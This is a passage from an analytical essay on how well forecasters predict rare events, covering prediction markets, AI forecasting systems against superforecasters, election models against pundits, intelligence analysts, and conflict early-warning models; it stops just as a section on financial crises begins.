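Interest rates also keep prices above zero. In 2025 people bet about $3.3 million on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and betting against it paid 5.5% a year, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). A trader who can earn 4% elsewhere has no reason to pay more than about 96 cents for a "no" contract that pays a dollar in a year, even if "no" is certain, so "yes" can stay near 4 cents. *Will Jesus Christ Return in an Election Year?* explains that people would buy "yes" because its price will go up if other traders need their cash back before the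 year ends. A 4% price on a distant event is therefore compatible with a real chance of 0.1%, or of zero.

A small amount of money may also be enough to move such a price. The price of the 2026 contract on Christ's return nearly doubled within hours, and the gambling news site InGame reports that traders were buying "yes" to win a side bet on the price.

Contracts on the worst catastrophes have the opposite problem, because nobody can collect if humanity dies out. A "yes" contract on extinction is therefore worthless at any probability, and a trader who believes the risk is 5% and one who believes it is 0.01% should both be happy to sell at 1 cent. A "yes" contract on nuclear war has value only if the market survives and money still matters to the winner.

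### AI systems against superforecasters

The newest forecasters are AI systems, and many of them pool forecasts internally. The startup Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares such systems with superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still ahead. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, Cassi's, was also the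 first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

The p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The institute also acknowledged that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the statistical link between them and newer questions becomes less reliable with time.

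Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone in July 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It also complained that some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series. And one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given, so a good score might only reflect copying.

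Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested that last point on 423,396 forecasts. ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and Dominus checked which entries improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest to showing an improvement, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017. Both leads are significant without the correction, and Dominus considers it fair to omit it for these two because other people had singled them out in advance.

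Another tournament, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids the worst of these problems. Metaculus's professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions. The professionals can discuss the questions with one another, but the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' team beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the lead had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a lead of 0.26 points by summer, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). These results are better evidence than ForecastBench that bots nearly match professionals, at least on ordinary short-term questions.

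Adding weaker forecasters to a pool can make its forecasts worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, far more than the top ten did. Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which protects against a few bad forecasters but not against a majority of weaker ones.

We can learn little about tail outcomes from either contest. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where a forecaster can gain little on the market unless the unlikely outcome happens. If an event priced at 5% doesn't happen, even a perfect forecast improves on the market's Brier score by only 0.0025, about a ninth of Cassi's average lead. Nearly all of that lead must come from more uncertain questions or from a few surprises. The superforecasters' side of the comparison uses just 57 resolved market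 questions, far too few to distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 0.1%.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example of forecasters underestimating AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander also reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. If so, they share an error that averaging their forecasts won't remove.

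## Have polls and models foreseen election upsets better than pundits?

Election polls provide the best-documented case of an error that averaging cannot remove. In November 2016, polling averages showed Hillary Clinton ahead of Donald Trump, but Trump won. The statistical models built on those polls all favored Clinton too, but they differed greatly on how likely she was to win.

Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance of winning the 2016 election, and Silver wrote afterwards that betting markets had Trump at 18% as the first votes came in. The New York Times model gave Trump about 15%, or 16% according to Mic's *2016 election forecasters*. Another poll-based model gave him about 12%, according to Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016). The Huffington Post's model gave Clinton a 98% chance, and Quanta Magazine (2016) reported that Sam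 Wang's Princeton Election Consortium gave her more than 99%.

| Forecaster | Chance of a Trump win | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 0.50 | −1.2 |
| Betting markets | 18% | 0.67 | −1.7 |
| New York Times | about 15% | 0.72 | −1.9 |
| Votamatic | about 12% | 0.77 | −2.1 |
| Huffington Post | 2% | 0.96 | −3.9 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | under 1% | over 0.98 | below −4.6 |

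Trump's win was therefore a tail outcome for the last two forecasters, but not for FiveThirtyEight.

Pundits' expectations are harder to judge because few of them gave odds. 270toWin's *Final Tally of Electoral Map Forecasts* (2016) collected the last maps from the experts it followed, and all except CNN's showed Clinton passing the 270 electoral votes needed to win. But most of the maps reached 270 only by counting states that leaned toward her, which suggests more doubt than a 98% forecast does. Silver argued that most mainstream journalists would have put Trump's chances far below 30%. That is plausible, since reporters had criticized FiveThirtyEight for ignoring early-voting figures that seemed to favor Clinton, but Silver was defending his own product, and the journalists' odds can't be scored because they were never published. Trump's own campaign put its chances at 30%.

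Both the models and the pundits failed to predict the winner. The models differed only in the probability they assigned to an upset.

### How the same polls gave both 1% and 29%

Clinton led by 3 to 4 points in the final national polls. Turning a lead into a probability requires an assumption about how far off the polls could be. Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points in the state that will decide the election, and that errors in the lead follow a bell curve centered on zero. The trailing candidate's chance then depends on how wide the curve is:

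| Standard deviation of the error in the lead | Trailing candidate's chance |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1% |
| 2 points | 7% |
| 3 points | 16% |
| 5 points | 27% |

This one assumption is enough to produce nearly the whole range of the 2016 forecasts from identical polls.

FiveThirtyEight based its assumption about polling error on the accuracy of polling averages in presidential elections since 1972. In the last week of a campaign, the national average had typically missed by about 2 points, which is more than sampling error can explain, and state polls had done worse. The model also allowed for more error when many voters were undecided or backed minor candidates. These voters made up about 12% of the electorate in 2016, compared with 3% in 2012. If they split three to two in favor of one candidate, that candidate's margin improves by 2.4 points when they are 12% of the electorate, but by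 only 0.6 when they are 3%.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins imply. Those margins cover only random sampling error and leave out other sources of error, such as people who never answer and wrong guesses about who will vote.

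For a poll of 600 people, the usual stated margin is plus or minus 4 points. With a typical error of 3.5 points, the actual margin is about 7. That margin is for one candidate's share, so in a two-way race the error in the lead is twice as large. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also found that polls of the same race shared an error of about 2 points on average. Adding more polls of that race doesn't reduce this shared error. Their data end in 2014, so the problem predates Trump's 2016 campaign.

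### Three states that moved together

Clinton would have won with 278 electoral votes if she had held Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Suppose, as an invented example, that Trump had a 20% chance in each state and needed to win all three. If the polling errors in the three states were independent, his chance of winning the election would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose there is a 25% chance that pollsters throughout the region have missed the same kind of Trump voter. If they have, Trump wins each state with a probability of 65%, and if they haven't, with a probability of 5%. Each state on its own still has a 20% chance of an upset:

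0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20

But the chance of winning all three is now

0.25 × 0.65³ + 0.75 × 0.05³ = 0.069

or 6.9%. The forecast for each state is exactly as before, and the tail is more than eight times as fat. A modeler who checked only the state forecasts would never notice the difference.

Silver considered correlated error the most important reason why FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a better chance than other models did. Its simulations included errors shared across a region or demographic group as well as national errors. The actual errors were much like those simulated. Clinton fell short of her polls by 4 points in Michigan, 5 in Pennsylvania and 6 in Wisconsin, but beat them by more than 5 in California, where the extra votes did not help her. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) gives a second reason, that FiveThirtyEight's adjustments moved the raw polls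 about 1.5 points toward Trump on average.

The forecasters disagreed about whether the polls had failed. In *Looking ahead* (2016), Wang wrote that they were "off, massively", whereas Silver called the error modest and in line with history. Silver's description fits the national polls, which missed by about 2 points. But *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017), which used state polls, found a much larger bias than in the previous presidential elections and attributed a sizeable part of the increase to undecided voters. Either way, a 5-point miss in a state is unremarkable if the typical error is 3 or 4 points, but almost impossible if it is 1.

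### Brexit, 2020 and 2024

Five months before Trump's win, British voters chose to leave the European Union. The final polls had "Remain" ahead by perhaps half a point, and "Leave" won by about 4, so the polls missed by more than they did nationally in the US. They had still shown a close race, while according to FiveThirtyEight, betting markets and London-based reporters had treated "Remain" as a heavy favorite. Silver suspected that leaving was unthinkable in their social circles. A plain reading of the polls was more accurate than either the pundits or the market, even though a market is supposed to correct for that sort of bias.

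The opposite happened in 2020, when the polls missed badly but the forecasts picked the winner. FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden an 89% chance of winning and The Economist's model gave him 97%. But FiveThirtyEight's forecast of the two-party vote was off by 1.75 percentage points, compared with 0.8 in 2016. Fisher (2026) notes in *US midterms 2026* that House polls also had the Democrats about 7 points ahead, and they won by 3. Biden's lead was large enough for him to win despite a polling error that would have defeated Clinton.

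In 2024 the main models ended close to 50–50, while the prediction market Polymarket gave Trump a chance of around 60%. Trump won all seven swing states. If those had been independent coin flips, he would have had a 1 in 128 chance of winning them all, so the sweep is another sign of how strongly states move together. The market scored better than the models, but if 60% was the right probability, it would take about 380 elections to show reliably that 60% was a better forecast than 50%.

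### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms allow a more direct comparison with experts. Three American publications, the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball, rate each race as safe, likely or leaning for one party, or as a toss-up. Cook's raters consider the district, the candidates and the national mood, and interview candidates and campaign professionals. In *The race raters are lowballing the Democrats* (2026), G. Elliott Morris, who runs the FiftyPlusOne model, suggests reading such ratings as probabilities: 50% for a toss-up, about 70% for "lean", 90% for "likely" and at least 97% for "safe".

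In mid-September, all three raters called control of the House of Representatives a toss-up. Cook rated 206 seats as at least leaning Democratic, 208 as at least leaning Republican and 21 as toss-ups, so the Democrats needed 12 of the 21. Morris estimated from the raters' past record that they were understating the Democrats' chances by about 30 percentage points. The raters later shifted, and by October 30 Cook expected the Democrats to win 227 to 240 House seats and gain two to six in the Senate, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Map shows 13 states where GOP dealt new blow in midterm election*.

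The Democrats won both chambers, with 255 to 260 House seats by early projections and a gain of at least eight in the Senate. Both results were above Cook's ranges. Morris's model also underestimated the Democrats. *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate* (2026) gives the model's median forecasts as 53 Senate seats, compared with at least 55 won, and roughly 240 House seats. The model's advantage was that its forecasts included a measure of uncertainty, and the Senate result fell within its interval.

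These were the final odds on Democratic control, from Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*:

| Forecaster | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (Silver's new site) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | not given |

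Morris reports that from August 1 the model's odds on control of Congress beat Kalshi's on all 95 days in both chambers. Those days count as closer to one success than 95, because the Democrats won and the model had been more confident in them than the market every day. For the same reason, the most confident forecaster came first on the House in 2026, whereas the least confident came first in 2016. The one encouraging sign of lasting skill is that Silver led the 2016 table and also finished first in 2026 across Morris's six measures of accuracy, ahead of Morris's own model.

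Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes a New York Times analysis that was more favorable to the markets. It found that they did no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign but did better as election day approached and the polls became outdated. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that elections elsewhere that year, in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, had produced big surprises relative to market odds.

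One of the Senate upsets came in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews, a Democrat, won even though the state's partisan lean alone favored a Republican by about 15 points. In late September, Solid Purple's *South Carolina Senate Race* (2026) gave her a 14% chance of winning. At that time, Cook and Inside Elections rated the race "likely Republican", which means about a 10% chance for the Democrat on Morris's scale, and Sabato rated it "safe Republican", which means at most 3%. A week before the vote, Call the Map's *South Carolina Senate 2026 forecast* (2026) gave Andrews a 24% chance. The polls it averaged had the Republican ahead by only 2.6 points, but its model put the margin at 4.9.

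The models therefore gave the upset a slightly higher chance than the raters did. But choosing a race because it ended in an upset favors whoever was most ready to predict upsets, as Lerch and colleagues described. A fair comparison has to include every seat. Morris made such a comparison and found that FiftyPlusOne was better calibrated at the seat level than the average model, the raters and the markets. However, he was evaluating his own forecast after a single election, in which one national swing affected hundreds of seats.

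Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Morris as saying that the Democrats would win 54 Senate seats if the polls missed as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. If the polls missed as they had in recent presidential years, the Democrats would win only 50, one short of a majority.

### How long it would take to find the best forecaster

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many presidential elections it would take to tell good forecasters from bad ones. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight had over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a pundit who flips a coin. Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer. If the favorite truly has an 89% chance in every election, a forecaster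 who always says 89% needs 2,588 years to pull reliably ahead of one who always says 85%.

Grimmer and colleagues argue that treating each presidential election as 51 contests, counting the District of Columbia, adds little evidence because a forecaster's errors in different states are correlated. Extra engineers helped little with the dam for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, 51 contests provide less evidence than five independent ones.

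They also simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating it as the truth, and estimated how long it would take to show that the model was better than a rival. Against The Economist's forecast, it would take 84 years using state-by-state Brier scores, compared with 1,208 years using the squared error in electoral votes. Even the 84-year estimate assumes that elections don't change in character. A model can also score better on the average state but worse at predicting the winner, because a few swing states decide the result.

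Congressional races provide more data, with 435 House seats contested every two years. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that a model's success in those races would carry over to presidential elections, which pose problems of their own. They are probably right if the aim is to choose the best presidential model, but congressional races are direct evidence on the wider question of whether poll-based probabilities deserve any trust. Modelers can also test their assumptions separately from their final odds. The 608 races in the polling study show that an assumed error of one point would have been far too small, even though they can't show whether 29% was right for Trump.

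Despite the long waiting times, a single election can discredit an extremely confident forecast, though it can't rank moderate ones. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance, 29 times what a 1% forecast gave him, so his win was strong evidence against the 1% forecast. Against a 15% forecast, the ratio is only about two. If Clinton had done 2 points better everywhere, she would have won with 307 electoral votes, and the evidence would have favored a 99% forecast for her over FiveThirtyEight's 71% by a factor of just 1.4. The forecaster behind the Huffington Post's 98% concluded in an essay for the Center for Politics that marketing such probabilities to the public is "at best a disservice".

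It is also unclear whether more polling data improves forecasts. Some political scientists ignore horse-race polls and predict the vote from "fundamentals" such as economic growth, often months ahead. According to Grimmer and colleagues, the average fundamentals forecast missed the two-party vote by 1.0 point from 2008 to 2020, and the average poll-based forecast missed it by 0.9. The poll-based forecasts were more accurate in the first two elections and less accurate in the last two.

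Elections are close to the best case for systematic measurement because pollsters can question the people who will decide the outcome, the date is known, and there is a long record of past polling errors. FiveThirtyEight used that record to produce a sensible figure in 2016, and no pundit's published forecast from that year can be shown to have been better. Yet competent modelers with the same polls estimated chances that differed by a factor of 29 or more. In fields without such a record, a model's tail probability depends even more on its builder's assumptions.

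## Who foresees wars and upheavals better, scored forecasters or country specialists?

Nobody can poll the few people who decide whether to start a war, so governments employ analysts who know the countries and can read secret reports. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tested how well outsiders could forecast the same kinds of events. It sponsored four yearly tournaments in which five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on political and economic questions. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, won every year by a wide margin.

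The project showed that the way people make and combine their forecasts matters a lot. Many people took its results to mean that well-read amateurs had beaten the professionals, but the evidence for that is thin.

### How the Good Judgment Project won

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers had to have a bachelor's degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that 2,246 people started the first year. Almost two-thirds of the recruits had some postgraduate training, so they were far from a random sample of the public. Each earned $150 for the year, regardless of accuracy.

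A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers at any time.

The project also ran experiments within the tournament, randomly choosing some volunteers for about 45 minutes of training in looking for reference classes, averaging whatever estimates they could find and watching for overconfidence. It also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams. After the first year, it put the 60 best performers into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

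This table gives Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The published figures use Brier's original version, so they are halved here, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0.25:

| Forecasters | First week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.08 |
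| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.035 |

Untrained people working alone were barely better than a coin flip when a question was new. Working in teams improved accuracy more than training did. The superforecasters were far more accurate than everyone else, even in the first week, partly because the project had picked them for their accuracy. Their accuracy didn't fall back toward the average in the second year, as it would have if they had only been lucky in the first.

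*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) links accuracy to intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, using more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that the strongest behavioral predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. Training and teamwork also improved scores, even after the researchers allowed for the timing and number of updates. The link between updating and accuracy may only reflect diligent people reading the news as the deadline approached.

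The project's final advantage came from its pooling rule. The rule took the geometric mean of the odds, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the result toward 0% or 100% by an amount estimated from earlier data. Mellers and colleagues report that this beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. Tetlock and colleagues report that the best pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure counts each question once for every day it was open, so easy questions that stayed open a long time count heavily.

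### Did amateurs beat analysts who had secret information?

In a Washington Post column of November 1, 2013, David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepts and other secret data. His source was an unnamed participant in the project. This became the best-known claim about superforecasters.

The study usually cited for this comparison is by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official in charge of the forecasting tournaments, and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project's best pooling method with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a classified market where government analysts traded with play money. On 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014, the project's Brier score was 0.15, about 35% lower than the market's 0.23 (lower scores are better).

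Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed this evidence for the consultancy Arb Research in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). They point out that the two sides combined their forecasts in different ways. The project also ran an ordinary prediction market for some of its volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

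So similar volunteers did worse than the analysts, matched them or beat them by a third, depending on how the project pooled the volunteers' forecasts. This suggests much of the 35% advantage came from the pooling rule. Nobody applied the same rule to the analysts' forecasts, which might have improved just as much.

The winning method combined a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of regular volunteers. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, acknowledge that no data from that year directly compare superforecasters with the analysts. They add that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so it can't have been based on the finished study. Ignatius may have seen results from the year before.

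Goldstein and colleagues also chose the best of about 20 methods after seeing their results, which normally makes the chosen method look better than it is. The exaggeration is probably small here, because several other methods came within 2% of it.

It is also unclear how many of the analysts were experts on the questions they answered. They picked their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble, as Christian Ruhl pointed out in a comment on the review. The volunteers were paid, while the analysts may have treated the market as a break from work.

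technicalities and colleagues found only one study, then unpublished, that set a crowd of forecasters against a crowd of experts. The forecasters won by about 3%. The best published study they found had forecasters and health professionals performing about equally well. The review was a short project, and its conclusions come with stated doubts, but the 30% claim clearly needs better support than it has.

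### How good are the analysts?

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had attached probabilities to their judgments, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. They were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts.

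The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the share of events that happened. If that share is b, uncertainty is b × (1 − b). For the Canadian forecasts, the sum was

0.074 = 0.240 + 0.016 − 0.182

The Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (discrimination divided by uncertainty), compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasts. The analysts were slightly underconfident, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident.

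The Canadians and the Good Judgment Project answered different questions, so these numbers don't show that the Canadians would have beaten the Project. The analysts' forecasts came from their own reports, and some may have been easy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, again found that the analysts' skill was very good, and its evidence didn't support the idea that easy topics explained it. Mandel and Barnes had also left out forecasts with vague wording or unclear outcomes. When they put each group back in, using neutral values where necessary, the Brier score rose only to 0.090 in one case and 0.097 in the other.

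But an uncertainty of 0.240 means that either 40% or 60% of the events happened, so most of them weren't tail outcomes. This matters when correcting the analysts' underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme would have improved their calibration, and the practical version of this correction turns every 10% into 0%. That improves calibration on average, but it would also turn a 1 in 10 warning of war into a statement that war is impossible.

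The American reports are harder to score because they usually express likelihood in words rather than numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, posted 99 forecasts from 41 classified reports as questions on the analysts' prediction market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability implied for each forecast. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from the outcome, compared with 42 points for those inferred from the reports.

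The market's users saw later news, but that doesn't seem to explain the market's lead, which was smaller when more time had passed between the report and the question. The market's low probabilities were also more reliable. One of the 33 events it put at 20% or less happened, compared with four of the 19 that the reports seemed to put that low.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalyzed the data. The five readers had also given their own forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's (Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188), so a crowd was evidently not needed to match the market. Readers who were poor forecasters also tended to extract poor forecasts from the reports. The original study may therefore have measured the readers' forecasting skill more than the accuracy of the reports.

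Even so, the readers' disagreements show how vague the reports were. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, readers' interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more.

### Why good conflict models give so many false alarms

Statisticians have tried to forecast political crises without relying on expert judgment. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, built the best-known early model, which Jack Goldstone and colleagues described in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). The model uses only four facts about a country: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighboring states and discrimination by the state. With data from 1955 to 2003, it was over 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable. Regime type was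 the strongest predictor.

An accuracy of 80% sounds like enough to act on, but crises are rare. Suppose that a model correctly flags 80% of the countries heading for a crisis and correctly clears 80% of the rest, and that crises begin in 2% of countries each year. Over 1,000 country-years, the results would be:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Cleared | 4 | 784 | 788 |
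| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 warnings come true, or 7.5%. For half of the warnings to come true without the model missing more crises, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 1.6%, or 16 of the 980 quiet cases.

The model is still useful. A flagged country is about 15 times as likely to have a crisis as a cleared one, and a government that watched only those flagged, a fifth of the world's countries, would catch four-fifths of the crises. But the government can't treat each flag as a prediction, because a flagged country's risk of civil war is only 7.5%. That may well justify sending a diplomat, though probably not evacuating an embassy.

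The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a newer project run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of political violence up to three years ahead. It combines many statistical models to forecast violence for whole countries and, in some regions, for small squares on the map.

Much of the apparent skill of any such warning system can come from wars already under way. Imagine 150 countries, 30 of them at war. If 90% of the wars continue into the next year and 2% of the peaceful countries go to war, predicting that every country will stay as it was will be correct for 27 of the 30 countries at war and about 118 of the 120 at peace. This method is over 96% accurate but never predicts a new war. A fair test of a warning system has to score the peaceful countries separately, and in this example only two or three of them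 go to war each year.

A more basic reason new wars are harder to forecast than continuing ones is that the data beforehand often look much the same as in many poor or badly governed countries that stay at peace. Forecasters of a continuing war have plenty of evidence, such as armies in the field and last month's death toll.

### Ukraine, February 2022

In Ukraine, more fighting in the east was easy to forecast because Russian-backed forces had been fighting there since 2014, but a full-scale invasion was harder to foresee.

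US intelligence nevertheless foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In early December 2021, the Washington Post reported an American assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly in early 2022. On January 19, President Biden guessed publicly that Russia would "move in". On February 18, he said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russia did so on February 24.

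Many people who knew the region well disagreed. Andrey Kortunov, who headed a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow, said afterward that he had not thought such an operation plausible. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. Other specialists, including Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, who study the Russian military, correctly argued in January that the buildup pointed to a large operation.

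The doubters reasoned about what Russia stood to gain. They were largely right about how much an invasion would hurt Russia, but wrong to think Putin saw it the same way. Those who followed the movement of troops and equipment had evidence more like the broken leg in Meehl's example, because few countries assemble an invasion force on that scale and then send it home.

It's hard to judge the public forecasting sites separately in this case because their users were reading the American warnings in the newspapers. A rising probability on a site such as Metaculus therefore partly reflected the work of intelligence analysts. We also can't tell from a single invasion, or a single election, which of several moderate forecasts was better.

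Correctly predicting the invasion also does not imply a good understanding of the war. American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, but it did not.

### Iran, February 2026

Prediction markets raise a different problem, since some traders may know about a war before it starts. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Bloomberg reported that the analytics firm Bubblemaps had identified six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1 million by betting on an American strike by that date. Some had bought shares for around 10 cents each only hours before the first explosions.

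If those traders had inside information, they profited from it without giving the public much warning, since the price was still around 10 cents on the day of the attack. The contract paid out only if a strike came before a deadline that was hours away, so the low price doesn't mean traders thought war was unlikely in general.

The accounts' success isn't proof of a leak either. A bet fairly priced at 10 cents on the dollar wins one time in ten by luck, and investigators looked for suspicious accounts after they knew which bets had paid off. New accounts that bet on nothing else are more suspicious than ordinary winners, but they should be compared with all the similar accounts that bet on earlier dates and lost.

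A clear case of insider trading would show that a market can reveal a decision somebody has already made, but it would provide little evidence about whether crowds can foresee wars. Testing foresight would require prices from weeks or months earlier.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Most of this evidence comes from forecasts of events no more than a few months ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, some of which nobody could score until 2022. Participants had estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated which borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

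Both kinds of change were uncommon. Of the 42 nuclear questions with a 25-year horizon, five ended in a "yes", as did 9 of the 40 border questions. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts:

| Forecaster | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Base rate, known with hindsight | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

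Specialists clearly forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than non-specialists. They gave the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from non-specialists. They also gave lower probabilities than non-specialists to the countries that didn't, so they were not just alarmists about their own subject. In 1997 one participant wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

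Specialists had no advantage on questions about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helps where people can learn lasting rules about cause and effect. For example, building a bomb takes particular materials and facilities, and a country needs strong reasons to accept the sanctions that follow. Secessions may follow fewer such rules. This is a reasonable guess, but two topics are not enough to test it.

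The samples were small, with 4 nuclear specialists among 13 participants in 1988 and 11 among 34 in 1997. The five "yes" answers also came from only three countries, since the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. The reported statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, which makes the specialists' lead look more certain than evidence from three countries can justify.

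Participants also could not answer 1%. They had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The study shows that specialists were better at picking out likely proliferators, but it provides very little evidence about their skill with small probabilities.

The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists on nuclear proliferation put it at 5% within ten years, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists had the best record on proliferation, but their Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the non-specialists'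 0.73.

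## Do risk models and market prices anticipate financial crises?

Banks have far more data than anyone who forecasts wars. A share index has about 250 daily returns a year, and traders revise its price every few seconds. But thousands of trading days may include only one or two crises, so a model can fit nearly all of its data well and still be badly wrong about the crises that ruin banks.

### Putting a number on a bad day

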